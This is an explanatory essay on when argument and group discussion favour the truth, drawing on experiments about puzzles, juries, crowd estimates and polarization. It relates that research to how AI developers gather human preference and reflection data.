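# When argument fails to favour the truth: judgmental, political and moral questions, and what this means for collecting reflective preferences

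## What does it mean to say that argument favours the truth?

When people argue over a logic puzzle or a mathematics problem, they usually end up with more right answers than they started with. Psychologists have studied this effect of argument exchange (people, or AI systems, giving each other reasons for and against an answer) since the 1980s, and on some puzzles it is very large. People argue far more often about whether a policy is wise or an act is wrong, but it is much less clear that these arguments bring anyone nearer to a right answer, or what "right" would mean there. This matters in practice because AI developers train their systems on human judgments and sometimes ask people to think or deliberate before they judge.

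### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The best-known explanation of why argument works comes from the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that the main function of reasoning is the social one of finding arguments that will convince others and evaluating the arguments others make. The traditional view is that reasoning exists to help the individual thinker reach better beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber use "function" in the biologist's sense, meaning the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. They accept that solitary reasoning sometimes corrects a mistake, but doubt that this explains why humans can reason at all. Mercier and Sperber (2019), a summary of their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), treats solitary reasoning as a derivative use of the ability.

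The theory starts from the problem that listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can be mistaken or lie. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave that name to the mental mechanisms people use to guard against being misinformed. Such vigilance is compatible with trust, just as pedestrians on a crowded street trust each other not to collide but still pay some attention to where everyone is going. A listener can be vigilant towards the source (is she competent and honest?) or towards the content (does this fit with what I already believe?).

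Argument can persuade people because they check what they are told against what they already believe. Suppose Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara thinks he has one. Andy may not take her word for it. So she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, which Andy has noticed too or will readily believe, and he can then see for himself what the visits suggest. In general, the speaker offers premises that the listener accepts and shows that it would be incoherent to accept them and reject the conclusion. But if the listener's existing beliefs are badly wrong, a false conclusion can fit them better than a true one.

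If reasoning evolved for this purpose, speakers and listeners should use it differently. A speaker who wants to convince others should look for reasons that support her own side. She can start with a weak one, because listeners will point out its flaws and she can then improve it. A listener should be choosier about which reasons to accept. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber accordingly described people as biased and lazy when they produce reasons. This bias is usually called "confirmation bias", but in New Humanist's *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017) they preferred "myside bias", because people show no urge to confirm ideas they do not share.

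Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this division of labour by having people evaluate their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 online participants five short syllogisms and asked for an answer and a reason for each. The participants then saw the problems again, this time with what they were told was another person's answer and argument. On one problem, the argument was in fact the participant's own, and the experimenters attributed a different original answer to the participant. Of the people who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They were also better at judging the argument than they had been when they gave it. When it supported an invalid answer, 66% rejected it, compared with 41% when it supported a valid one. A second experiment with 174 people gave almost the same figures (58% overall,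 69% for invalid answers and 43% for valid ones).

About half the participants noticed the switch, and those who had answered correctly noticed more often, so the result comes from a group in which people who had answered wrongly are overrepresented. Syllogisms are also dry, and the result may not carry over to everyday arguments. For those, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people's prior beliefs influence their ratings of an argument more than its quality does, so listeners may be stricter than speakers and still not be very strict. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) set out to replicate and extend this finding in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

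### Where argument works best

The standard demonstration uses the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. Many people pick the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

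Only about one person in ten solves the task alone. When David Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, the success rate rose to between 70% and 80%. Later comparisons also found that groups did better, though by a smaller margin. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one with success rates of 9% alone and 50% in groups, and another with 20% and 63%.

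In the usual pattern, which psychologists call "truth wins", the whole group adopts the right answer once one member has understood the problem. This holds best for intellective tasks, which have a correct answer that someone can demonstrate within rules the group accepts. But a group could also reach the right answer without weighing arguments, by deferring to whoever seems cleverest or most confident. Mercier and Sperber reply that cleverness is hard to spot in such groups and correlates only 0.33 with success on the Wason task, and that people in the transcripts hold out until someone has convinced them. Deference to confidence is a more serious alternative explanation. In a 1997 study of pairs solving easy mathematics problems, Zarnoth and Sniezek found 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

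In 2014 Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They first removed all cues to confidence. Forty-two students in Paris each solved three problems that invite a wrong first guess. (For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball; the ball costs 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind.) Each student then read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, without tone of voice or words like "obviously". Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions and switched on 18 of them. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched.

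A larger online version used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick; Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. After being given one argument, 65 of the 166 people with the usual wrong answer changed their minds, and none of the 19 who had understood the puzzle did. Those most confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds than the others who gave it. When the experimenters altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one person in 26.

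Then came real discussion. Students at the University of Neuchâtel tackled the same puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% were right; after discussion, 63%. Eleven groups contained at least one member who had solved it, and all 11 finished with the right answer. In five of them a single person talked round companions who had all agreed on something else, and in four the person with the highest confidence was not one who had been right. (A twelfth group had a correct member and did not settle on "yes". It argued that widowers, for instance, fit neither category, and the researchers left it out.)

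Trouche and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for problems where arguments would matter most. The experiments show what argument can do under good conditions. In a later review, Moshman noted that groups can also be less rational than their members.

### The truth advantage

The wrong-to-right rate is the fraction of people with a wrong initial answer who switch to the right one. The right-to-wrong rate is the fraction of people with the right initial answer who abandon it. To compare good conditions with bad ones, we use the truth advantage, which is the first rate minus the second. For the Paris students it was 45% minus 0%, or 45 percentage points.

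Comparing accuracy before and after an argument can be badly misleading, because accuracy can rise even when argument doesn't favour the truth. Suppose that 200 of 300 people start wrong and 100 start right, and that 30% of each group switch. Sixty people move to the right answer and 30 move away from it, so 130 are now right, and accuracy has risen from 33% to 43%. Argument favoured neither side, and people could have switched at random. Accuracy rose only because more people started wrong than right. If instead 30% of the wrong group and 20% of the right group switch, the truth has a real advantage of 10 percentage points, but accuracy reaches 47%, only slightly higher than in the first case.

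| Right at the start | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Truth advantage | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 300 | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 33% → 43% |
| 100 of 300 | 30% | 20% | +10 points | 33% → 47% |
| 100 of 300 | 20% | 30% | −10 points | 33% → 37% |
| 210 of 300 | 30% | 20% | +10 points | 70% → 65% |

As the lower two rows show, accuracy can rise even when argument favours the wrong answer, and fall even when it favours the right one. If *p* is the share of people who start right, *w* the wrong-to-right rate and *r* the right-to-wrong rate, accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*. The change is zero when *p* equals *w*/(*w* + *r*). If *w* is 30% and *r* is 20%, accuracy stays the same when 60% of people start right. A group that starts out 70% right therefore becomes less accurate, even though each wrong person is more likely to switch than each right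 one.

Even the two rates can be misleading when they come from open discussion. A person in the minority hears more people argue against their answer than a person in the majority does, so the rates depend on how many people hold each answer as well as on the quality of the arguments. The printed-argument experiments avoid this problem because everyone in the comparison reads one argument against their own answer.

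### Three kinds of failure

In some cases, argument may not favour the truth at all. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that, on certain probability problems, arguments for the accepted answer were no more convincing than arguments for the rejected one. This is perhaps not surprising, since experts had disputed some of those answers for years. Trouche and colleagues found a less extreme case when they gave arithmetic problems to 10-year-olds. On two of the problems, children with the correct answer persuaded 14 of the 15 groups they were in. On a problem about a stamp collector who buys and sells, they persuaded only eight of 13, and being right predicted the group's answer no better than being confident did. The children who solved this problem fully understood it, but they had trouble getting the others to see the answer. The difficulty was one of demonstrability, the degree to which someone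 who has the correct answer can show others that it is correct.

It is worse when argument favours the wrong answer. In 1993 Levin and Druyan had children discuss a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and the discussion left more of them wrong than before. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were wrong had the better case, given the concepts that 13-year-olds have. A possible adult example comes from the syllogism study by Massolo and colleagues, in which two items had a believable conclusion that did not follow. The premises of one were that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. On average, students working alone got 1.22 of these two items right, while groups got 0.99.

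Individuals were right 61% of the time on these items and groups about 50%. This drop could have happened without argument favouring the wrong answers. As the arithmetic above suggests, when more than half the people start right and both sides are equally likely to switch, accuracy falls towards 50%. In a second study with 115 students, the groups' shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance.

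Finally, some questions have no answer key, meaning no accepted standard, independent of the discussion, for judging which answer is correct. The truth advantage is undefined for these questions. A researcher can still count how many people change their minds and in which direction, but cannot sort the changes into wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong without first settling what would make an answer right, which is often what is in dispute.

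A question about a controversial subject can still have a definite answer, such as whether the conclusion that abortion is wrong follows from given premises. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi gave 111 Argentinian students syllogisms about abortion, and discussion raised accuracy from 67% to 77%. The experimenters could not have scored accuracy if they had asked whether abortion is wrong. The groups seemed to reach correct answers differently than they did with syllogisms about neutral facts, where "truth wins" had been the best fit. On abortion, a majority rule matched 48% of their correct answers and "truth wins" only 21%. Massolo and Traversi wonder whether members were defending their stance on abortion instead of the logic. They call this highly speculative, and because 92% of the students were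 on the same side of the issue, the study provides little evidence about disagreement.

### Preference data and reflection

Much of what AI developers ask people resembles that last question. Preference data are recorded human judgments of which output, action or principle is better, and developers use them to train or steer AI systems. Typically, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same request, and developers then train the system to produce replies like the ones raters pick. Some comparisons can be checked against a correct answer, as when the request is to add up a sum. Others can't, such as which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder, or which of two principles an AI system should follow when they conflict.

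A quick choice may reflect a response's length, its flattery or the rater's first impression. People who collect preferences therefore sometimes add a reflection procedure, which is any step that makes raters think, read arguments or deliberate before they give their judgment. They hope to capture a view the rater would still hold after considering the reasons.

The success of argument in groups only partly supports that hope, because thinking alone and reading someone else's argument can have quite different effects. The second 2016 experiment by Trouche and colleagues included both. Participants gave a fast, intuitive answer to each syllogism, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. They changed 13% of their valid answers and 17% of their invalid ones, a difference well within chance, and the average score stayed at 2.9 out of five. Scores improved only at the next stage,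 when participants read an argument that they believed came from someone else. A rating form that asks people to write down their reasons before choosing is much closer to the justification stage, where scores did not improve.

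## What happens when nobody can show that an answer is correct?

The children who solved the stamp collector's problem understood it but often could not convince their groups. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin classified group tasks by how demonstrable their answers are. Intellective tasks, such as arithmetic, are at one end of his scale. Judgmental tasks are at the other end; they call for an evaluation, a judgment of taste or a choice of policy, and nobody can demonstrate that one answer is correct. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, count many aesthetic, political and ethical questions as judgmental. They also describe a wide grey area between the two, where a correct answer exists but the group may not see why it is correct.

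### What a demonstration needs

In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating an answer to a group. As Kerr and colleagues restate them, the members must share a system for evaluating answers, and the group must have enough information to find the correct one. Members who have not found it must be able to recognise it when someone presents it. Whoever has found it needs the ability, motivation and time to show that it is correct. The bat-and-ball problem meets these conditions easily, since everyone accepts subtraction, the question gives the prices, and checking the answer takes a few seconds.

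Without a shared system, a speaker runs out of premises that the listener has to accept. Two members of a hiring panel can agree on every fact about a candidate and still disagree about whether experience matters more than potential, and neither can prove the other wrong. Kerr and colleagues suggest that people in this position fall back on consensus to decide what counts as a valid answer, which gives large factions influence out of proportion to their size.

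A group can also share a system that is wrong, because "correct" in Laughlin's sense means correct by standards the group accepts. Galileo's inquisitors took it as given that everything revolved around the earth. By their standards he was wrong, even though he could point to moons going round Jupiter. In a milder example, an American football team that has just scored can sometimes choose between kicking for a tie and gambling on a harder play to win. Logic does not settle which is better, but Laughlin and Earley found in 1982 that groups treated the gamble as demonstrably correct, apparently because their members believed the point of sport is to win.

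Group members need to share the relevant information, not just hold it between them. Collins's *Group decision making* describes a study by Stasser and Titus in which people chose between candidates for president of a student government. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. The experimenters then divided the information so that each member's share made an inferior candidate look better. Groups then rarely chose the best candidate, although their members together still had all the information they needed. People tend to discuss what they all already know. Some questions also depend on facts that nobody has yet, such as whether a new policy will work, so even sharing everything would not settle them.

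Not every listener can recognise a correct answer. The 10-year-olds with the stamp problem failed to, and adults would also fail if a specialist showed them a correct proof in advanced mathematics. A listener who cannot follow the content can only judge the source, so the speaker's confidence may determine which answer is accepted, as it did for some of Zarnoth and Sniezek's pairs.

Finally, someone who could demonstrate the answer may not bother. Group members also want to get on with each other and make a good impression, and people waiting to speak lose some of their ideas. Kerr found in 1992 that large factions had less of an advantage when the issue mattered less to the group. If nobody cares much, an answer with a single supporter may do about as well as one with several, and whether it is true makes little difference to how well it does.

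### From individual answers to a group answer

To see how much the missing conditions matter, we need a way to predict a group's answer from its members' first answers. James Davis provided one, the social decision scheme, in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). For each way a group's members might be divided before they talk, a scheme gives the probability that the group will end up with each answer. Under the "truth wins" scheme, a group is certain to end up right if at least one member starts out right.

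Suppose that each member of a five-person group has a 40% chance of being right alone, and that chance alone decides who is in which group. If *p* is the individual's chance of being right, the share of groups that start with exactly *k* right members is

C(5, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of five. With *p* = 0.4, for example, the share with exactly two right members is 10 × 0.16 × 0.216, or about 35%. To get the group's success rate, multiply each share by the probability that the scheme assigns to a right answer from that starting point, and add up the results.

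| Right members at the start | Share of groups | One is enough | Two are needed | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 25.9% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 34.6% | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 23.0% | right | right | right |
| 4 | 7.7% | right | right | right |
| 5 | 1.0% | right | right | right |
| Groups that end up right | | 92% | 66% | 32% |

The people and their first answers are the same in all three columns. If one correct member can convince the others, the group does far better than its average member. If a correct member needs an ally (a scheme called "truth-supported wins"), the group still does better. Under majority rule it does worse, because the correct answer is a minority view among individuals and becomes even rarer among groups. If individuals are right 60% of the time, majority rule helps, and 68% of groups are right. Kerr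 and colleagues give the example of the 1992 US presidential election, in which a lead of six percentage points among voters became 37 points in the electoral college, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there.

Majority rule treats true and false answers alike, so it shows how far open discussion can distort the truth advantage. Suppose that everyone adopts the majority answer in their group. If 40% of people are right at the start, 18% of those who are wrong switch to the right answer and 48% of those who are right abandon it, so the truth advantage is about −30 percentage points. If 60% are right at the start, the two rates swap and the advantage is about +30 points. The advantage is higher in the second case because more people started with the right answer, and their arguments need not have been any better.

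Laughlin predicted that "truth wins" would fit the most demonstrable tasks, that correct members would need support as demonstrability fell, and that majorities would decide judgmental tasks. Findings largely match these predictions. According to Kerr and colleagues, majority schemes have the widest empirical support of any kind, and they describe how groups settle attitude questions, bets and jury verdicts. A scheme only summarises where groups start and finish, so a majority scheme doesn't imply that members just count votes. A larger faction also puts forward more arguments, which people may find convincing.

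In the grey area, a scheme can even favour the wrong answer. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins showed this in 1990 with the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. (A stranger is more likely to be a bank teller than to be both a bank teller and a feminist, however much she sounds like a feminist.) They tested people alone and then in groups of four. When two members had avoided the error and two had made it, only 31% of the groups avoided it. With three members right, 42% did. Across all 567 group judgments, about 34% of members had been right alone, but only 27% of the groups were right. Even when all four members had been right, six groups out of 16 went wrong, so some of those members had probably been lucky the first time. Probability theory determines the correct answer here, but the members seem to have found the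 wrong answer easier to argue for.

### Juries

A jury's task lies between solving a logic puzzle and settling a matter of taste. Jurors share the evidence and some legal rules, but usually nobody can prove the verdict correct. Most of what psychologists know about juries comes from mock juries, in which volunteers consider a staged or written trial. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) summarises the laboratory findings: a jury with at least two thirds of its members on one side usually returns that side's verdict, and a jury without such a majority generally acquits or fails to agree.

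In a 1988 review, MacCoun and Kerr found that a faction favouring acquittal was more likely to prevail than an equally large faction favouring conviction, a pattern known as the leniency asymmetry. The standard of proof is a plausible reason. Jurors accept that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a juror arguing for acquittal needs to establish only one such doubt, while a juror arguing for conviction has to rule out every one. This one shared rule makes the case for acquittal easier to demonstrate, but it doesn't make juries more accurate in general, since it helps guilty defendants as well as innocent ones.

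The leniency asymmetry may not hold in real juries. A few field studies found no asymmetry, or found that the faction for conviction had the advantage. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that how those studies coded their data may have biased the results. The laboratory finding is better supported than any claim about real juries.

Experimenters can learn something about the quality of a verdict without knowing which verdict is right. They give two sets of juries the same evidence and change only something jurors must legally ignore, such as the defendant's looks. If the verdicts differ, the juries are biased. Kerr and colleagues looked for studies that compared individuals with groups on this and other kinds of bias. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases, with only one study for seven of them. Groups amplified individual bias more often than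 they reduced it or left it unchanged, but not consistently enough to support a general rule.

Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Suppose that an irrelevant fact raises the share of individual jurors who would convict from 45% to 55%. If 11-person juries decided by simple majority, their conviction rate would rise from about 37% to 63%, so a bias of 10 percentage points would become one of about 27. Now suppose that the evidence is weak and the same fact raises the share of jurors from 5% to 15%. Almost no jury would have a majority for conviction with or without the fact, and the bias would shrink to about a quarter of a point. Two teams could therefore study the same bias with the same methods and reach opposite conclusions about whether deliberation helps, because one used a close case and the other a lopsided one.

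Kerr and colleagues used this to reinterpret the best-known evidence that deliberation corrects bias. In 1978 Kaplan and Miller had mock jurors consider an attempted manslaughter trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor was obnoxious. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was obnoxious. After 10 minutes' discussion in juries of 12, there was no significant difference. Kaplan argued that jurors know they should disregard such things, so they mostly talk about the evidence. But the experimenters had also made the evidence against the defendant either strong or weak, and when the evidence clearly favours one side, a majority process would shrink the difference even if nobody reasoned any better.

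Later evidence also counts against the idea that discussion reliably filters out irrelevant information. *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990) reports that a defendant's attractiveness affected mock jurors' judgments only after they had deliberated, when they shifted towards acquitting the attractive defendant. Majority rule can magnify a bias that was too small to detect, though it cannot create one.

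The same amplification can be useful. *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* reports an experiment in which people had to combine a base rate (how common something is in general) with information about a particular case. When individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it more. But when the information about the case came from an inaccurate source, individuals sensibly gave it little weight, and groups gave it even less.

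### Why estimates can still improve

Discussion can do more than lead a group to adopt the majority view, even when the correct answer is hard to demonstrate, as it is for most everyday questions. Numerical estimation questions are a useful example. They have correct answers, but often nobody in the group knows the answer or could prove it.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 5,180 people at a live event. The speaker asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each one alone. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. After discussion, individual errors were 31% smaller on average. On the questions the groups did not discuss, a second attempt reduced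 the error of averaged answers by less than 3%, so the improvement did not come from having more time to think.

More surprisingly, the average of just four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. The average of many independent guesses is usually better than most of the guesses, because people who guess too high cancel out people who guess too low. Discussion could have weakened this effect, since people who talk to each other start to make the same mistakes.

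The reason becomes clearer if we split the error into two parts. Let *b* be the bias, meaning the error that people share on average, and let *s* be the spread of individual guesses around that shared error (their standard deviation). The expected squared error of an average of *n* independent guesses is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

A larger crowd shrinks only the second term. With 1,400 people that term is close to zero, and almost all the error that remains comes from the bias they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias *b* is 20 and the spread *s* is 60. The crowd's expected squared error is then about 403. If discussion cuts the bias to 10 and the spread of group answers is 30, four groups have an expected squared error of 100 + 225, or 325, which is lower than the crowd's. A single group would have an expected squared error of 1,000, more than twice the crowd's.

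In the real data, the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, though the evidence was modest (*p* = 0.03). Guesses moved closer together within each group, while the groups moved further apart. Averaging revised guesses therefore worked better when each came from a different group. The average of five revised guesses, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first guess. This benefit depends on keeping the groups separate, so that their remaining errors can cancel out.

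It is less obvious how one minute of talk could reduce a shared bias. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules that groups might have used, such as taking the median, deferring to the most confident member or giving less weight to outlying guesses. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a laboratory replication with 100 people, participants rated how much various procedures had contributed, and "We shared arguments and reasoned together" got the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10. People may overstate how much they reasoned together, so the simulations are probably better evidence.

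People can demonstrate parts of an estimate. Perhaps nobody in a group knows that players scored 145 goals at the 2010 football World Cup. But someone may remember that there were 64 matches, and others will accept that two or three goals is typical for a match. Anyone can then work out that the total should be between 128 and 192, which gives a person who guessed 600 a good reason to lower their guess. The group shares a system (multiplication) and has enough information to rule out many wrong answers, even if it cannot single out the right one. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes follow-up work that fits this account. Groups instructed to break an estimate into parts had smaller errors than other groups (a small to medium effect, 0.26 standard deviations). Averaging the answers of individuals who did the same thing alone didn't produce the same benefit, perhaps because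 people in groups catch each other's bad assumptions.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, compared three types of question in much larger groups. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 visitors sat in rooms of 22 to 212 people. They thought about one problem in silence for five minutes, then discussed it with the people sitting around them. On logic and mathematics problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the majority answer. (In an earlier study of this type, with groups of 11 to 25, most people supported the right answer in three of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards.) On factual estimates, such as the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, discussion improved individual answers, and the average improved or stayed as good as before.

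Mercier and Claidière also asked two ethical questions, one of them about how much compensation to pay a worker who loses a little finger in an accident. People answer with a number here too, but there is no true value for the average to approach, so the answers could not be scored for accuracy. Instead, Mercier and Claidière sorted them into types, such as a sum of money, a monthly allowance or the cost of medical treatment, and tracked how many people gave the most common type. They had included the questions as a control, expecting that discussion would not move the answers in any systematic direction. Without a true value, the formula above has no *b*, and when people's answers converge, nobody can tell whether a shared error has shrunk or grown.

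### A proof and a research proposal

Two cases from 2026 lie near opposite ends of Laughlin's scale. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, his employer Anthropic's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. No one could have read the whole proof in a day, but no one needed to, because mathematicians who use Lean already accept its rules, the code spelled out every step, and a computer checked them. People still have to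 make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the one they meant, but that takes far less reading than the proof.

In the other case, experts have no such procedure for deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge this, which first required measuring how well people do. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 short proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Because there was no answer key, the study measured agreement between researchers instead of correctness. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with one researcher's preference. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person matched the label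 about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model.

Even the 77% figure makes the judges look better than they are, because the 92 pairs are the clear cases. A pair was included only if a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before this selection, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

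Baig and colleagues credit discussion with some of the improvement, but their data are too thin to confirm this. They report that discussion and selection for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Across all levels of confidence, however, agreement was 49% after discussion, no higher than before. Among strongly confident judgments alone, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Averaging the partners' original scores gave just 57%, which slightly favours discussion because it suggests that the 68% does not come merely from combining two opinions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that reading and discussion together took only about 10 minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

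Higher agreement would not necessarily mean better judgment, either. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) uses simulations to work out when people who agree are more likely to be right, assuming that their estimates are independent and unbiased. Baig and colleagues protected independence to some extent by comparing researchers who had not talked to each other, but they could not check for a bias that all 10 might share, such as a preference for fashionable projects.

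Their recordings of the discussions show which of Laughlin's conditions were missing. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A partner can quickly correct either problem, much as with a logic puzzle. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. The group lacked the information to settle these, and in many cases nobody has it yet. In 21% the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or combined them differently. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred the simplest proposal because it was a sensible first step, and her partner marked it down because it was not new. They explained their reasons and understood each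 other, but neither changed their ranking.

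## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion?

People who already agree tend to change their views when they talk, usually moving further in the direction they were already leaning. Psychologists call this group polarization, although it doesn't require a split into opposing camps. For example, a group that mildly favours a new tax before discussion tends to favour it strongly afterwards.

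### From risky choices to attitudes in general

Psychologists came across the effect while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise characters facing a dilemma, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. They had to name the lowest chance of success at which they would still recommend the riskier choice. Groups that discussed the cases usually accepted more risk than their members had on average. Other researchers repeated the result in a dozen countries and found that members' own advice also shifted, even when the group did not have to agree.

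The "risky shift" turned out to be a special case. On some dilemmas groups moved towards caution, generally where individuals had already leaned that way. Then Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that discussion could also make attitudes unrelated to risk more extreme. French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their poor opinion of Americans got worse. EBSCO, in an overview of the research, concludes from this work that the topic must matter personally to the participants for this to happen. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop reported that discussion made groups of relatively prejudiced students more racially prejudiced, and groups of relatively unprejudiced students less so.

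Part of the shift can occur without anyone adopting a more extreme view than the majority already held. Suppose that five people rate a proposal from −3 to +3, and that four give it +2 and one gives it −2. Their average is +1.2. If the dissenter gives in, the average rises to +2. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed experiments and found that shifts occurred mainly in groups with a majority on one side and a minority on the other. They proposed that much of the effect comes from minority members joining the majority, which would make it another result of majority rule, measured as an average instead of a verdict. But this can't be the whole explanation. One study in their review found that individual positions became more extreme. *Group Decision Making*, a section of a Macmillan psychology textbook, also reports that a group's decision sometimes goes beyond every member's first rating.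 A compromise between those ratings could not produce such a decision.

A group's decision can also shift without its members changing their views. In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) considered it important to distinguish choice shifts from group polarization. A choice shift is the difference between the group's joint decision and its members' initial views, and a determined majority can produce one without changing anyone's mind. Group polarization is a change in the members' own views.

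### New arguments, or keeping up with the others

In the 1970s Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory, which attributes polarization to the arguments people learn from each other. Suppose three neighbours are discussing whether to close their street to cars. Between them they know six arguments for closing it and two against, all equally convincing.

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
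|---|---|---|---|
| Ana knows | 1, 2 | A | +1 |
| Ben knows | 3, 4 | A | +1 |
| Carla knows | 5, 6 | B | +1 |
| Each knows after sharing | 1 to 6 | A, B | +4 |

All three start out mildly in favour. They then share all their arguments, and nobody gives in to pressure or ignores an argument. Each of them now knows six arguments for and two against, so the balance has gone from +1 to +4.

How far the neighbours move depends on how they combine arguments. If each argument in favour counts as +1 and each argument against as −1, adding them up quadruples the neighbours' support, while averaging them raises it only from 0.33 to 0.5. Hinsz and Davis varied both the number and the persuasiveness of arguments in an experiment and found that both mattered. They concluded that a version of the theory based on weighted averages was incomplete because it left no room for the effect of number.

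The direction of the shift depends on which arguments the group's members know. If the neighbours had known six arguments against and two for, distributed in the same way, they would have moved just as far towards keeping the cars, even though the street and its traffic would be the same. If all three had known the same arguments from the start, the theory predicts that they would not have shifted. Stasser and Titus (1985) made this point in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, when they set out the theory behind their study of student-government candidates. When members already know the same arguments, discussion may reassure them but gives them little reason to change their position.

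In principle, sharing arguments can reverse a group's leaning. Stasser and Titus describe three people who together know seven arguments for option A and four for option B. Each person knows all four arguments for B but only three of those for A, so each leans towards B by one argument. If they shared everything they knew, A would lead by three. Groups often fail to do this, partly because people tend to bring up information that supports the option they currently prefer. Stasser and Titus called A the "best" option only in the sense that most of the group's information supported it, and said explicitly that this did not make it correct.

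Another explanation for polarization is social comparison. People like to think they are at least as committed to a worthy position as those around them. When they learn through discussion that others lean the same way, they move further to keep up or stay ahead. If this is right, people should polarize after merely hearing each other's positions, even if they hear no reasons for them.

Supporters of social comparison pointed out that people expect others to choose less extremely than they do, and admire choices that differ from their own. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice* offered another explanation for both facts, based on two experiments with 122 female students. The students attributed milder choices to others because they were less certain what others would choose. They admired extreme choices because they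 took them as a sign that the person had persuasive reasons.

Evenly divided groups provide a sharper test. If people shift because they compare themselves with others on their own side, the two halves should move apart. If they shift because of the arguments they hear, the halves should move closer together, since each knows arguments the other has not heard. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with such groups, involving 455 students, in which the halves moved much closer together. The groups' averages also shifted in the usual way, but by far less. The gap closed least on the most popular topics, which fits persuasive arguments theory if people have already heard both sides of a popular topic.

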